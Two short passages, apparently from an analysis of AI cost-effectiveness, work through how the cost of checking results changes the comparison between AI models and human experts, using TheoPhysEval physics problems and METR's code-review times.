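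The cost of checking also matters to the buyer. TheoPhysEval's problems came with answers, so marking them cost almost nothing, but a physicist with a new problem has no answer key. If checking the model's result takes half of a $500 day, the total is about $252, roughly half the expert's $500. The expert's work needs checking too, because the human solutions also contained mistakes. With the same half-day check for both, the totals are $750 and $252, so the expert costs about three times as much as the model, compared with 200 times as much when checking is left out.

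METR found that maintainers of its own software project took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each attempt by a model or contractor. If a maintainer reviews one attempt by a model and does the job personally when the attempt is no good, this saves time on average for a five-minute job only if the model succeeds more than 70% of the time. For a 20-minute job, a success rate of 18% is enough. But finding a good attempt among eight could take 28 minutes, longer than doing the 20-minute job personally.
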